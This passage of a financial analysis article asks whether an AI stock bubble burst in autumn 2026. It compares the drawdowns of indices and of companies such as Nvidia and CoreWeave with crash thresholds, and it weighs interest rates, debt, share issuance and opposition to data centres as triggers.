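Kaul had predicted on 9 November that Anthropic's IPO would go through, but not at the valuation of more than $2 trillion that people had expected a few weeks earlier. He was right about the sale, as the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By 4 December it was worth about $2.2 trillion.

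### Did the bubble burst?

The answer depends on how large a fall must be to count. Investors call a fall of 10% from a recent peak a correction and one of 20% a bear market. Greenwood, Shleifer and You defined a crash as a fall of 40% within two years.

| | Largest reported fall from peak | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 | 11.6% (20 November) | 10% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 18.1% (20 November) | 10% |
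| Philadelphia Semiconductor index | about 28% or more (estimate) | 20% |
| Nvidia | about 48% (20 November) | 40% |
| CoreWeave and Nebius | 50% or more (5 November) | 40% |
| Meta | 12% to 13% (23 October) | 10% |
| Alphabet | 8% (23 October) | None |

The figures for CoreWeave, Nebius, Meta and Alphabet stop before the worst of the selling, so their largest falls were probably bigger.

The Nasdaq Composite came close to a bear market on 20 November, when it closed 538 points above the 22,080 threshold. On the morning of 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 did reach the 20% fall that marks a bear market, Reuters reported, but investors usually go by closing prices, and shares recovered that afternoon.

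The semiconductor index lost 12% on 5 November and 10.73% on 20 November, its two worst days, for a combined loss of 21.4%. The Nasdaq lost 8.4% over the other days between 6 October and 20 November. If chipmakers did no worse than the Nasdaq on those days, their index fell by about 28% over the whole period. It could have lost considerably more, given how far Nvidia fell, but a loss of 40% would have required a 24% fall over the other days.

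Xinhua put Nvidia's drawdown at "more than 40 percent" and 이 put it at about 48%, a loss of $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion from a value of nearly $6 trillion. Both figures exceed the 40% threshold in Greenwood, Shleifer and You's study, but they applied that threshold to whole industries. Single companies fall that far much more often, because bad news about one company can leave its competitors unharmed.

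A crash, which the study defines as a 40% fall within two years of the peak, was still possible for the AI trade as a whole. The Nasdaq would have to fall to 16,560 by October 2028, which is 32% below its close on 4 December.

In past falls, the first two months were a poor guide to what followed. The Nasdaq lost 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, more than it did in autumn 2026, but reached a new record by the end of June. In 2000 it fell 37% from March to late May, then rose 35% by mid-July, and many investors must have thought the worst was over. It then fell again, to 78% below its March peak.

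All three thresholds also measure only how far shares fall, and even fairly priced shares can fall 20% in a recession. OpenAI's flat revenue may therefore matter more than the 2.4% fall that followed it. If AI companies' revenue stops growing, the October prices were too high even if shares never fall 40%. But two months of flat revenue at one company are not enough to establish that growth has stopped across the industry.

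### Which triggers were present on the worst days?

Interest rates can explain the fall on 14 October but not the one on 20 November. The ten-year US bond yield was about 5.28% when shares peaked. It dropped to 4.91% on 20 November as investors bought government bonds for safety.

That drop in the bond yield should have helped shares. If investors in October required an 8% return from a company whose cash flow they expected to grow by 5% a year, and the required return then fell by as much as the bond yield, the company's shares should have gained about 14%. For the shares to lose 18% instead, as the Nasdaq did, investors must have cut their growth forecast to about 4% or demanded a larger premium for risk. Either change would be a loss of confidence in AI profits, and Dalio considers such a loss a less important cause of burst bubbles than a shortage of cash.

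High interest rates also continued to hurt shares. Throughout the second half of November, traders considered a December rate rise by the Federal Reserve almost certain. The ten-year Treasury yield was back at 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

Debt was clearly a factor on 5 November. Reuters reported that higher rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money, and that the threat to data centres made lenders even more nervous. The annual cost of five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 12.7% of the sum insured. This implies a 21% chance of default each year, compared with about 3% for SpaceX in October. CoreWeave was again among the big losers on 20 November and 4 December.

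The best evidence for Dalio's view is that higher interest rates were hurting the neoclouds by early November. He had said that the bubble would begin to burst when higher rates started to hurt. On the worst days, though, AI shares fell after bad news about construction, Nvidia or OpenAI, and debt made some companies more vulnerable to that news.

The timing suggests that new shares contributed to the November sell-off. Anthropic sold $81 billion of them on 19 November, in the middle of the Nasdaq's worst fortnight, and some investors probably sold other technology shares to pay for them. But on Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, a sale of that size would lower the market by only about 0.7%, whereas the S&P 500 lost 5.6% in those two days. There was also no comparable share sale on 5 November, when investors worried that Anthropic's might not happen.

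Wealth taxes are the least likely explanation. A Democratic victory might have made them seem more probable, but the market rose on the first day after the election, and Trump could still veto a tax. Owners who feared one would also have had reason to sell all kinds of shares, but on 5 November AMD lost 17% while Amazon lost 2.2%, which looks much more like fear about data centres.

Investors also showed little sign of a general rush for cash. They bought US government bonds on 20 November 2026, whereas in March 2020 they were so short of cash that they sold even these bonds.

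The most common explanation for the fall on 5 November was opposition to data centres, which was not among the triggers in reports of Dalio's October remarks. Speaking in Singapore the same day, Rohit Sipahimalani of Temasek came closer to naming it when he listed regulation among his worries.
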